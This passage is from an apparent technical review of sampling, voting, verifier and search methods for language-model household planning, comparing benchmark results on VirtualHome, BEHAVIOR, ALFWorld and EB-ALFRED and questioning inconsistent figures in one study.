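- Programs that the model wrote and a computer then ran corrected 2.8 errors per 100 questions at k = 5 and introduced 0.7. At k = 6 they corrected 2.6 and introduced none.
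- Answers from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 errors per 100. But no combination clearly beat the better model alone. DeepSeek-R1-8B, corrected by Qwen3-30B, reached 83.6 per cent, and a vote of the same eight Qwen3-30B answers reached 84.0 without the weaker model's 16.

A separate test on gpt-oss-20b supports the idea that execution itself matters. Running the model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no votes. The gain came from only five questions, so its size is uncertain.

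### Weighting votes by confidence

Another remedy is to let confident candidates count for more. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, gave candidate i, with confidence score cᵢ, the weight

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

and returned the answer with the largest total weight. A large τ makes all weights equal, which is the plain vote, and a τ near zero leaves only the most confident candidate, which is best-of-N. Their best confidence score came from asking the model whether its own answer was correct and taking the probability it gave to "yes".

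In tests of nine open models on about 17,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, ten weighted votes matched about 18.6 plain ones, which is 46 per cent fewer samples. With equal numbers of samples, accuracy improved by only 1.1 per cent in relative terms, for example from 70.0 to 70.8 per cent. The weights carry limited information. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the right one scored higher 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A confidence score that reflects only how hard the question is, however accurately, gives every candidate answer the same weight and so doesn't change the result of the vote.

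Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations, with eight samples per question. With that many tests, about 14 should pass the 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. Only five did, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5 per cent of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of the rest.

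These results conflict less than they seem to. Althoubi's benchmarks had 83 to 500 questions each, too few to detect a gain of one point, so they can't rule out the improvement that Taubenfeld and colleagues found. The average gain in Althoubi's data was only 0.15 points on the 500-question set. Some scores may even be higher for wrong answers. Qwen3-8B tended to give higher probability to the tokens of wrong answers when reasoning was on, but to those of right answers when it was off. Bahuguna found that when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored that sample's answer by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Weighting seems to save samples on some models and add a point or less of accuracy, so its most sensible use is probably to break ties.

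Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranker on five features, including an answer's share of the votes relative to the leader and the similarity of the reasoning behind it. With Llama-3.1-8B and five samples, the ranker improved on plain voting by a relative 5.6 per cent, averaged over two question-answering sets and MATH-500. But Althoubi's trained combination of six signals gained nothing on benchmarks other than the one used to fit it, so a ranker for household plans would probably need to be trained on solved household tasks.

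### What carries over to household plans

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and science questions. The result closest to planning is on the Towers of Hanoi, where the prompt already contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out.

The same arithmetic applies to plans if the program counts canonical forms rather than texts, but the percentages do not carry over. GPQA questions have four options, and their writers made the wrong ones plausible, so wrong samples are more likely to agree. An open-ended plan can fail in dozens of ways, so its errors should vary more, which helps the vote. But correct plans also vary, particularly in BEHAVIOR, which splits their votes. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each task.

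The problem of a favourite wrong answer is likely to carry over to household plans, because many household errors have the same cause, which is that people leave things out when they write. Every model in Li and colleagues' tests put the chicken on the table, and more samples would almost certainly not have changed that answer.

How much this matters depends on the checks available. In action sequencing, a simulator can remove plans that skip opening the fridge door before the vote, however common those plans are. Ma and Zhang's results with programs also suggest that such checks help, since running the programs corrected errors that more reasoning did not. Goal interpretation has no such check, so voting is most likely to do harm there. A robot with five identical goal lists for "serve a meal" still has reason to ask where the chicken should go.

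## Scoring candidates with a verifier

A vote can return only an answer that the model gives often. Best-of-N with a model as judge can also return a rare one. A verifier, a model that judges whether a candidate is correct, rates each candidate separately, and the program keeps the one with the highest rating. For example, when asked to "serve a meal", models tend to put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. If four of five goal lists put it on the table and one puts it on a plate, a vote returns the table. If the verifier rates the plate list highest, the program returns the right list.

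A verifier can also make the program return a wrong answer when most candidates are right, for example if four of five lists are right but it scores the fifth highest. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it also gives the verifier more wrong answers to overrate. Suppose the verifier approves 80 per cent of right actions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and one of 16 candidate actions is right. If it judges each candidate once and the program breaks ties at random, the right action wins 17 per cent of the time, because four or five wrong actions usually pass as well. If it judges each candidate five times independently and the program averages the results, the right action wins 70 per cent of the time. Averaging reduces only errors that vary between judgements, so it doesn't help if the verifier always mistakes an armchair for a sofa.

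### How VEGAS chooses an action

VEGAS, the system of Singhi and colleagues, applies this procedure at every step of a household task:

1. The planner receives the instruction, its earlier actions and the camera images, and writes 16 candidates at temperature 0.7. Each consists of some reasoning and one action, such as picking up a sponge.
2. The verifier reads the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image and one candidate, including the candidate's reasoning. It writes out an argument and ends with yes or no.
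3. The verifier repeats this until it has judged every candidate five times.
4. The program counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and averages the five values.
5. The robot carries out the action with the highest average, and the cycle starts again from the new image.

Each step therefore takes 16 planner calls and 80 verifier calls. In one example, the instruction specifies "a sports object" and the planner proposes the sponge. The verifier generates an argument that a sponge is not a sports object, then outputs "no".

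Five yes-or-no judgements give only six possible scores, so several of the 16 candidates will often tie for the highest. A sensible way to break the tie is to take the action that most of the tied candidates propose.

Training the verifier required examples of mistakes, and collections of household demonstrations contain almost none. Singhi and colleagues therefore took about 4,500 successful runs for one benchmark and 6,500 for the other, and asked OpenAI's o3 to write a failed version of each. The errors included choosing the wrong object, choosing the wrong destination and skipping a precondition, such as trying to pick up a tennis racket before finding it. For every action in both versions, o3 also wrote an explanation and a yes-or-no label. Singhi and colleagues then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on equal numbers of right and wrong actions. When they generated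 the data with a much cheaper model instead of o3, success on the first benchmark fell only from 71 to 69 per cent.

### What the trained verifier added

The two benchmarks are LangR, with 800 test instructions, and EB-ALFRED, with 300. Both use unfamiliar rooms, and wordings or tasks that differ from the training data. The table shows success rates in per cent. In the first three rows, the untrained verifier is the trained verifier's base model without the extra training.

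| Benchmark | Planner | Planner alone | With untrained verifier | With trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangR | Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 65 | 64 | 71 |
| EB-ALFRED | Qwen 3B, fine-tuned | 44 | 44 | 49 |
| EB-ALFRED | Gemma 4B, fine-tuned | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| EB-ALFRED | Qwen 72B, as released | 30 | – | 38 |
| EB-ALFRED | InternVL 38B, as released | 24 | – | 35 |
| EB-ALFRED | Gemma 27B, as released | 19 | – | 23 |

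Sampling 16 actions and letting an untrained small model choose among them was no better than greedy decoding, so the gain came from training the verifier. On LangR, the gain was largest for instructions to move three objects, where success rose from 64 to 82 per cent although the planner was trained on moving two. On EB-ALFRED, the Qwen planner's success rate rose from 22 to 34 per cent on long tasks but fell from 48 to 41 per cent on tasks that identify an object by its appearance. Each of these categories has only 50 tasks, and the Gemma planner did slightly worse on the long tasks, so which tasks will benefit is hard to predict.

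Singhi and colleagues also compared VEGAS with self-consistency at the same number of model calls. When VEGAS used 96 calls to propose and judge 16 actions, self-consistency used all 96 to propose actions and chose the most common one. On EB-ALFRED, self-consistency improved with more calls, but more slowly than VEGAS, as we would expect if the most common action is wrong on many decisions.

The verifier may depend more on the planner's text than the design suggests. A version that received no images did as well on LangR (71 per cent) and almost as well on EB-ALFRED (47.5 against 49 per cent), probably because each candidate's reasoning describes the scene. If that reasoning describes a closed fridge as open, a verifier without images has no evidence of the error.

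VEGAS avoids only some of the training. Adding the verifier leaves the planner's weights unchanged, but the verifier itself is fine-tuned on thousands of annotated runs. The small planners had also been fine-tuned. The last three rows of the table are closest to the procedure in this report, because they show a small trained verifier improving a large planner not adapted to the task. The best of those combinations reached 38 per cent, but the fine-tuned Qwen 3B planner reached 44 per cent without a verifier.

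### A scorer that learns while the robot works

VEGAS trains its verifier in advance on imagined mistakes. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflective Test-Time Planning, whose scorer instead learns from the results of actions the robot has carried out. The system uses three copies of one fine-tuned model. The action model samples several candidate actions at a high temperature. The internal scorer writes a short assessment of each candidate and gives the action a score from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. An external evaluator then reassesses that action based on its result.

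Some mistakes show only later. A small object placed in a large compartment looks like a success until a bigger object has nowhere to go. At milestones, such as leaving a room or failing repeatedly, the external evaluator therefore rescores the earlier actions with hindsight. The system trains the internal scorer to predict these later assessments. It also converts each hindsight score s into a reward,

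r = 2s/100 − 1

and adjusts the action model so that actions with positive rewards become more probable and those with negative rewards less so. A score of 75 gives a reward of 0.5, and a score of 20 gives −0.6. The action model and the internal scorer thus change their weights during use, while the external evaluator stays fixed.

Hong and colleagues tested the parts separately on long household tasks in BEHAVIOR scenes and on a simulated robot arm that fits objects into a cupboard. The figures are the percentages of household tasks completed and of objects the arm placed in some compartment.

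| Version | Household tasks | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step, fixed weights | 10.4 | 44.5 |
| Several scored candidates, fixed weights | 12.5 | 45.2 |
| One action per step, weights updated | 11.5 | 53.5 |
| Several scored candidates, weights updated | 33.7 | 60.2 |

For a builder who doesn't want to retrain the model, the first two rows matter most, and they differ very little. On the household tasks, the gain is about six successes in 175 tasks. Hong and colleagues explain that a scorer with no feedback from real outcomes gives confident but inaccurate scores. A single run of GPT-5 without scoring completed 20.7 per cent of the same household tasks, so with fixed weights a stronger model helped more than a scorer.

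With updating, the cupboard results rose from 53.0 per cent with one candidate to 60.0 with six, then fell to 58.8 with ten. The decline is small and could be chance, but a scorer that makes mistakes has more wrong candidates to overrate as the number grows. The best temperature was about 1.25, well above the 0.7 used in VEGAS. At 2.0 the arm did worse than with greedy decoding because too few candidates made sense.

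### Can a model judge its own plans?

Self-checking relies on the intuition that verifying a plan should be easier than finding one. For many problems in computer science, an algorithm can check a solution much faster than it can find one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that verification need not be easier for language models. If a model mostly retrieves something close to what it has seen before, the amount of computation a problem requires is a poor predictor of how well the model will do on it.

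In one study, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, on 100 problems of each kind. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered the same question repeatedly, and a conventional program picked out a correct answer. The problems included Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, and a version of it with misleading names for the actions. The table shows the percentage solved.

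| Method | Blocksworld | Blocksworld, misleading names | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 judges and retries | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Vote over 15 answers | 42 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 15 answers, checked by a program | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |

Self-judgement helped on ordinary Blocksworld but hurt everywhere else, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test on Blocksworld with misleading names, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. Its accuracy as a judge was still 79.6 per cent, because most of the plans were wrong; a judge that rejected everything would have scored 79.4 per cent. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to assess a verifier, and a builder should measure separately how often it accepts correct candidates and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

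A harsh verifier does less damage in best-of-N than in this loop, where each wrongly rejected plan makes the model write another, often worse one. Best-of-N only compares candidates, so a verifier that gives everything low scores still works if it scores correct candidates higher than wrong ones. If the verifier rejects nearly everything, the program has to choose at random, which uses extra model calls but on average does no worse than a single sample.

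Tests with models newer than GPT-4 are more favourable. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, ran a similar loop of up to ten retries with models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent when it judged its own plans, and to 89.3 when it voted over five judgements of each plan. A loop with a perfect checker reached 91.5. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts, but the small gap between voting and the perfect checker shows that the judging was good. On problems with up to seven blocks, the gap was wider (79.5 against 92.7). The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

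The result depended heavily on the instructions to the judge. The full prompt contained the rules of the puzzle and told the judge to simulate the plan one action at a time, looking up and checking each action's preconditions and writing down the new state. Bohnet and colleagues removed these elements one after another, on problems with three to seven blocks that a single answer solved about 56 per cent of the time.

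| Instructions to the judge | Solved after the retries (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, "verify each action" | 79.5 |
| Without the rules | 74.4 |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared with the loosest prompt, which only asked the model to reason about whether the plan was correct. The most common remaining error was accepting a wrong plan. Adding eight worked examples and requiring two judgements to agree before accepting a plan raised the result to 84.5 per cent, about the same as a majority of five (84.6 per cent).

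By 2025 the strongest models hardly needed this care on such puzzles. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked two models whether plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems with stated rules, were valid. GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, was right 99.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right 80.4 per cent of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. Having GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model for a conventional program to check worked less well than asking it directly. The program could not read 6.9 per cent of the translations and was right on 95.9 per cent of the rest.

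This is strong evidence that a current model can follow stated rules through a short plan. But where a builder has the rules, a simulator can run the same check exactly and cheaply. A model judge is most useful where no simulator is available, and the evidence there is thinner:

- *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) had four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, review 1,408 actions from household demonstrations by people. With a prompt that contained no examples, precision reached 100 per cent and recall 80 per cent, depending on the model. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised recall by a further 5 to 10 per cent without lowering precision.
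- Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, had a model compare a camera image taken after each action with a description, written beforehand, of what should happen. Against 300 human labels from a simulated household, its precision was 89 per cent and its recall 87. Text descriptions in place of images gave nearly perfect results.

The check in Zhu and colleagues' system happens after the action, so it can stop a plan that is going wrong but can't choose between candidates. Judging an outcome is also easier than predicting one. In Hong and colleagues' system, human reviewers found the external evaluator's comments factually correct 98 per cent of the time. The internal scorer, a copy of the same fine-tuned model, added little when it judged actions before they were taken.

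Bao and colleagues, who organised the 2025 Embodied Agent Interface contest, report more favourable results for model judges on household plans. The two leading teams both used one. The winners, AxisTilted2, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on corrections prompted by the official scoring program, and used it to judge and refine outputs for VirtualHome. The runners-up, SingaX, did no training. They collected candidates from Qwen, Gemini and GPT models and had a strong model score each for valid syntax, respect for the environment's limits and plausibility as a way to reach the goal. Bao and colleagues credit this design with reducing the errors that samples from a single model share. SingaX averaged 81.4 per cent on VirtualHome and 87.3 on BEHAVIOR, against 61.2 and 73.4 for a single run of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

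Those scores do not show how good the judge was, because SingaX had also rewritten its prompts using the scoring program's error logs. A difference in models also reduces the apparent conflict between the contest and VEGAS. The untrained verifiers in the VEGAS tests had three or four billion parameters, while SingaX used a strong general model. A builder with access to a similarly strong model may not need to train a verifier, though Singhi and colleagues did not test such a model.

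Neither judge solved the problem of misread requests. On goal interpretation in VirtualHome, AxisTilted2 scored 65.4 and SingaX 64.5, far below their scores on the other three tasks. A judge that learned from the same kind of human writing as the planner may well accept the planner's misreadings.

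## Measured gains over greedy decoding

Only a few studies compare greedy decoding with sampling and voting on household plans. The most direct comparison is Xu and colleagues' test of Structured Self-Consistency on all four tasks of the Embodied Agent Interface.

### Two small models in VirtualHome

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from Alibaba, which usually keeps to a required format, and OpenPangu-7B, from Huawei, which often breaks it. Neither model had extra training for the tasks. The researchers compared each model's greedy output with the one their procedure chose from five candidates. All scores are percentages.

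| Task and measure | OpenPangu, greedy | OpenPangu, five candidates | Qwen2.5, greedy | Qwen2.5, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 21.4 | 34.3 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Action sequencing, task success | 14.4 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Action sequencing, execution success | 17.7 | 34.1 | 37.4 | 42.3 |
| Subgoal decomposition, task success | 40.6 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Subgoal decomposition, execution success | 58.5 | 83.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
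| Transition modelling, F1 | 6.2 | 42.1 | 16.2 | 44.3 |

OpenPangu gained far more than Qwen. In subgoal decomposition it started 17 points behind Qwen and finished 10 points ahead. Xu and colleagues call this an "awakening" because they think OpenPangu could already plan but faulty formatting hid the ability. Qwen's F1 and task success rose by only 2 to 5 points on the first three tasks. Its F1 in transition modelling rose by 28 points, perhaps because even a model that handles JSON well has trouble with PDDL's strict syntax.

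Even in the best action-sequencing result, almost two thirds of the plans fail. Demirhan and Zadrozny's contest entry, which used GPT-4.1-mini without a vote, reached 68.9 per cent on a later set of VirtualHome tasks. The two sets differ, but the gap suggests that using a stronger model helps much more than voting with a weak one.

### Form errors and missing steps

Xu and colleagues also counted the errors in OpenPangu's action sequences. The last row below is 100 minus the sum of the others, assuming that each failed plan counts under only one error.

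| Outcome | Greedy (%) | Five candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran to the end | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Did not parse | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Invented an object or action | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Missed a step | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| Other errors | 9.2 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues often saw plans in which a seated robot tried to act without first standing up. In 2024 they put the share of missing-step errors at 19.5 per cent, so OpenPangu was unusually prone to missing-step errors.

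Missing steps became more common because the scoring program checks a plan's form first. For example, a plan may lack a closing bracket and also never open the fridge. With greedy decoding, it counts as a parsing error because the program can't run it. If the procedure picks a version that has the bracket, the program runs the plan as far as the closed fridge and records a missing step, so the plan still fails. Among OpenPangu's plans that parsed and used only real names, 66 per cent missed a step with greedy decoding and 63 per cent with the procedure, so the planning itself hardly improved.

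Xu and colleagues conclude that the procedure mainly corrects structure and grammar, but their figures suggest that most of OpenPangu's gain in task success, from 14.4 to 32.6 per cent, had another source. The share of its plans without parsing errors or invented names rose from 79 to 93 per cent. If the well-formed plans had kept reaching the goal at the old rate, task success would have risen to only about 17 per cent, or 19 if all the "other errors" are counted as faults of form. The vote may have removed errors that varied from one candidate to the next, but the prompts or the set of scored plans may also have changed.

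The procedure's filter should reject every output that cannot be parsed or that contains an invented name, yet 0.7 per cent of the chosen plans could not be parsed and 5.9 per cent contained invented names. The filter may test action names more strictly than object names, or the program may have returned an invalid output when all five candidates failed.

The JSON dictionary format can also drop a repeated walk during parsing. The published counts don't separate steps lost this way from steps the model left out.

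### Prompt, filter and vote

Xu and colleagues say that their procedure leaves the prompts unchanged and that all the gains come from sampling, validation and voting. But they also describe new prompts for each task, and in the detailed results they credit "structured prompts" together with the procedure. The new prompts contain rules that could raise scores without any sampling, such as the action-sequencing rule that the model must walk to an object before using it. If the greedy runs used simpler prompts, the comparison measures the combined effect of the new prompts and the procedure.

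The transition-modelling scores suggest that something besides selection changed. Xu and colleagues report that openPangu recalled 4.1 per cent of the annotated preconditions and effects with greedy decoding and 30.2 per cent with the full procedure. If each sample had the same recall as the greedy output, five independent samples together would contain at most 19 per cent of the annotated rules on average. The procedure returns one of the five samples, so selection alone could not raise recall above that limit.

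Precision and recall may have been swapped, but the problem would remain. Greedy recall would then be 12.3 per cent, and the reported result of 56.4 per cent would still exceed the limit of 48 per cent. Either single samples at temperature 0.7 were much better than the greedy output, or the two runs differed in their prompts or tasks.

Four runs on the same tasks with the same prompt could separate the causes of the gain: the greedy output, one random sample, a random sample from those that pass the filter, and the winner of the vote. Xu and colleagues report only the first and last. They say they tracked the share of outputs that pass the schema check, which would help separate the filter's effect from the vote's, but none of their results tables includes it.

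The swap is easiest to see in Qwen's goal interpretation results. The main table lists the greedy run's precision as 49.2 per cent and its recall as 16.1 per cent. A second table splits the same goals into object states, relations between objects, and required actions, with precision from 9.0 to 26.7 per cent and recall from 28.3 to 72.3 per cent. The overall figures pool these three kinds of goal, so each must fall within the matching range, but they do so only if precision and recall are swapped.

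Swapping precision and recall leaves F1 unchanged, but it changes the interpretation. Xu and colleagues report that the vote cut Qwen's precision by 64 per cent and more than tripled its recall, and they attribute this to voting favouring longer goal lists. With the greedy figures the right way round, precision rose from 16.1 to 17.9 and recall from 49.2 to 51.3, so the vote did not trade precision for recall.

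The results by kind of goal also contradict the paper's statement that all three kinds improved. With voting, Qwen's F1 fell from 36.4 to 35.8 for object states and from 22.3 to 19.5 for relations, such as the chicken being on the plate. It rose only for required actions, from 16.0 to about 21, mostly because the model listed fewer unnecessary actions.

The paper's introduction gives maximum gains of 7.3 per cent in task success and 12.1 per cent in execution success. Neither figure matches any row of the main table, either as percentage points or as a relative change, so the table is the better source.

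### How many plans lie behind the percentages

Xu and colleagues describe 338 test cases for each task. This can be checked, because a success rate must be a whole number of plans divided by the total. Qwen's subgoal scores fit 338 cases, since 196 successes give 57.99 per cent and 213 give 63.02. Its action-sequencing scores don't fit 338 but do fit 305, with 99 working plans from greedy decoding and 109 from the procedure.

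A gain of ten correct plans is weak evidence that the vote helps. How weak depends on how many plans the vote corrected and how many it spoiled, which Xu and colleagues do not report. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 10, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. They also report only one result per setting, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown.

OpenPangu's figures are harder to reconstruct. Its greedy results also fit 305 plans, with 44 successes and 158 plans that missed a step. With the procedure, its task-success and error percentages fit 270 plans instead of 305, with 88 successes and again 158 plans that missed a step. If that total is right, the percentage of plans missing a step rose only because the total was smaller.

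If 35 plans are absent from the second total, they may correspond to requests for which the method produced no plan, since the published algorithm returns nothing when all five candidates fail the filter. Counting them as failures would lower task success from 32.6 to 28.9 per cent, which is still twice the greedy rate. However, a total of 135 would fit the percentages equally well, and would mean 44 successes, the same number that greedy decoding achieved on 305 plans.

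The subgoal results raise the same doubt. OpenPangu's scores with the procedure, 73.33 and 83.33 per cent, are possible only if the number of plans is a multiple of 30. It could be 330 or as few as 30, but not 338. OpenPangu's very large gains therefore need to be repeated, with the counts published, before anyone relies on their size. Qwen's smaller gains are more believable, although the question about the prompts applies to them too.

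### Voting on single household actions

Other tests of voting in household settings choose one action at a time and show little improvement. In the Soft Self-Consistency experiments of Wang and colleagues, voting raised CodeLlama-34B's success rate on ALFWorld by 1.8 points, or two or three more successes in 134 tasks. They counted votes by exact text, so putting actions into a canonical form first might have worked better.

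Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Vanguard*, tested a different use of agreement. A small model samples four actions at temperature 0.7. If enough of them agree, the robot takes that action; otherwise a larger model writes the step. The tasks come from EB-ALFRED, the household benchmark that VEGAS used, but the test is easier. At each of 1,849 steps, the model picks the next action from eight options. It sees the correct history so far, so earlier mistakes don't carry over.

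The table gives the percentage of steps on which the chosen action was right, for two families of models.

| Method | Qwen3-VL (2B and 8B) | Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| Random choice among its four candidates | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Larger model alone | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| Vote, with the larger model as fallback | 72.7 | 71.3 |
| Separate judge, with the larger model as fallback | 77.4 | 76.3 |
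| At least one of the four candidates right | 76.3 | 83.2 |

In the Qwen3-VL test, the vote passed 39 per cent of the steps to the larger model and scored 72.7 per cent. Passing on the same share at random would give about 67 per cent, so agreement did pick out the easier steps. But the larger model alone still scored higher. In the Qwen2.5-VL test, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one, and the vote with fallback beat both by a few points.

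A separate judge, which looks at the camera image and estimates the probability that a candidate is right, did better than the vote in both families. Mao and colleagues also ran whole episodes, in which early mistakes do carry over, in BabyAI, a set of simple tasks in a simulated room. When the task was to reach a named object, the small model succeeded in 37 of 100 episodes, the larger model in 61, and the small model with judge and fallback in 86. They did not test the vote there.

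The vote without a fallback is closer to the ordinary procedure, and Mao and colleagues report it only for web and phone tasks. On two sets of web tasks, it raised the small model's accuracy from 42.4 to 47.2 per cent and from 43.8 to 46.3. On phone tasks, accuracy fell from 32.4 to 30.1.

More samples can make the loss worse. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that success on Online-Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, fell from 22.6 per cent with one candidate action per step to 15.1 per cent with twenty. The vote probably split because the agent described the same action in different words. Success fell even though the experiment grouped similar actions before counting them, so rough grouping is not always enough. Household actions have a fixed vocabulary, so they are easier to put into a canonical form than website actions.

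### Executable plans and search

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much an executability check adds to a schema check, which leaves missing steps in place. The paper tests its system on VirtualHome and ALFWorld. A model first explores the home through camera images and records the facts needed for the task. A language model then writes a plan from those facts. The system takes the formal goal from the benchmark's annotations.

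Their version of the check is a form of constrained decoding in which the permitted actions depend on the state of the home. If the fridge is closed, the model can't write "put the milk in the fridge" and has to choose another action, such as opening the door.

They also tested a search that tries many continuations of a plan and spends more effort on those that the model assigns a high probability and that have scored well so far. A finished plan scores highest if it reaches the goal. Otherwise, its score depends on how far it is from the goal, as estimated by standard formulas from conventional planning. This table shows Qwen3.5-27B's task success rate in per cent.

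| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Longer reasoning before the plan | 59.0 | 16.9 |
| Greedy decoding, executable actions only | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search, any actions | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Search, executable actions only | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, blocking impossible actions was enough to solve nearly all the tasks. There are four kinds of task, such as putting things in the dishwasher, and no successful plan had more than eight actions. A plan that can run to the end there usually achieves the goal.

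ALFWorld is harder. Successful plans had up to 30 actions, and the robot often has to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it away. The check doesn't reject an executable plan that strays from the task or omits the heating. Only the search uses the goal, but without the check, much of the search is wasted on plans that can't run. Either method alone solved less than a third of the tasks.

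The experiment included no vote and used different VirtualHome tasks from those of Xu and colleagues, so the two sets of gains can't be compared directly. It is still relevant to OpenPangu's missing steps, because an executability check detects that kind of error.

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed search order, plus one observed fact about each container, is enough to solve ALFWorld. Some agents receive a list of currently possible actions, which reveals that fact. Albinhassan and colleagues withheld the list, so it does not explain their result, but a good score on ALFWorld may still require less planning than it appears to.

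### Which models gain most

Strong models gain less from voting, because they make fewer errors and their answers differ less from run to run. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of questions about business documents, compared up to four runs each of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models with lower accuracy in a single run gained more from voting.

The same holds for a household agent that uses a scorer. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter model that reached 88.1 per cent on ALFWorld after training on the task. Best-of-N raised this to 91.0 per cent, or four more tasks out of 134. The last round of training had added only slightly more than two points.

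Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. CodeLlama-34B failed four in five ALFWorld tasks and gained almost nothing from the vote, while OpenPangu, with a similar failure rate in action sequencing, reportedly doubled its success. If its figures are right, OpenPangu made many errors that varied between candidates or that a program could detect. For a model that already follows the format, as Qwen mostly did, voting after a schema check seems to add about 3 to 5 points on plans and subgoals. The executability constraint added 17 points on ALFWorld and 37.5 on VirtualHome, using a single greedy output and no vote.

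## Comparison with fine-tuning

Sampling adds computation to every request, while fine-tuning requires it once, after which a single output should be right more often. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the contest that Bao and colleagues ran at NeurIPS 2025 on the Embodied Agent Interface, where 58 teams could train models, rewrite prompts, draw many samples or combine these.

### Final scores

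The table shows F1 for goal interpretation, task success for action sequences and subgoals, and the mean of F1 and planner success for transition modelling. The last column shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with one output per request and no examples in the prompt.

| Simulator and task | AxisTilted2 | SingaX | CtrlAct | Re2 Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, goal interpretation | 65.4 | 64.5 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 37.8 |
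| VirtualHome, action sequencing | 82.6 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| VirtualHome, subgoals | 78.7 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| VirtualHome, transition modelling | 99.9 | 99.7 | 96.5 | 99.4 | 68.1 |
| **VirtualHome, average** | 81.7 | 81.4 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 61.2 |
| BEHAVIOR, goal interpretation | 99.6 | 86.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| BEHAVIOR, action sequencing | 98.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
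| BEHAVIOR, subgoals | 97.0 | 79.0 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 59.0 |
| BEHAVIOR, transition modelling | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 77.1 |
| **BEHAVIOR, average** | 98.5 | 87.3 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 73.4 |

AxisTilted2 averaged 90.1 across both simulators, and SingaX averaged 84.3. CtrlAct took third place with 81.39, ahead of the Re2 Agent with 81.36. The Re2 Agent won a separate prize for the most innovative approach.

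### What the four teams built

AxisTilted2, a team of two, first generated training data. A general model such as GPT-5-mini wrote an output for a development task, and the benchmark's official evaluator scored it. If the output had errors, a program added the error log to the prompt and asked the model again, up to eight times. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the corrected outputs. It retrained all the weights of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it used two Nvidia H100 processors and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

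Pradeep and Sreekala (2025) report in *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making* that their best subgoal system for VirtualHome used a generator without fine-tuning. Gemini 3.0 did best in this role once its prompt included five solved tasks with similar names. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter judge then reviewed each output and suggested corrections. A filter ignored the judge's objections when Gemini's answer agreed with that of the best fine-tuned planner, on the assumption that the judge was probably wrong in those cases.

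SingaX did no training, but it used feedback from the same evaluator to improve its prompts. GPT-5, working inside a code editor, read the complete error log from the development tasks, summarised the mistakes and rewrote the prompts to prevent them. One new rule required the model to open any closed container before using it. The new prompts also contained templates for common tasks, which the team checked by hand. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) list ten gains from this step, between 2.4 and 33.7 points, in *EAI Challenge in NeurIPS 2025*.

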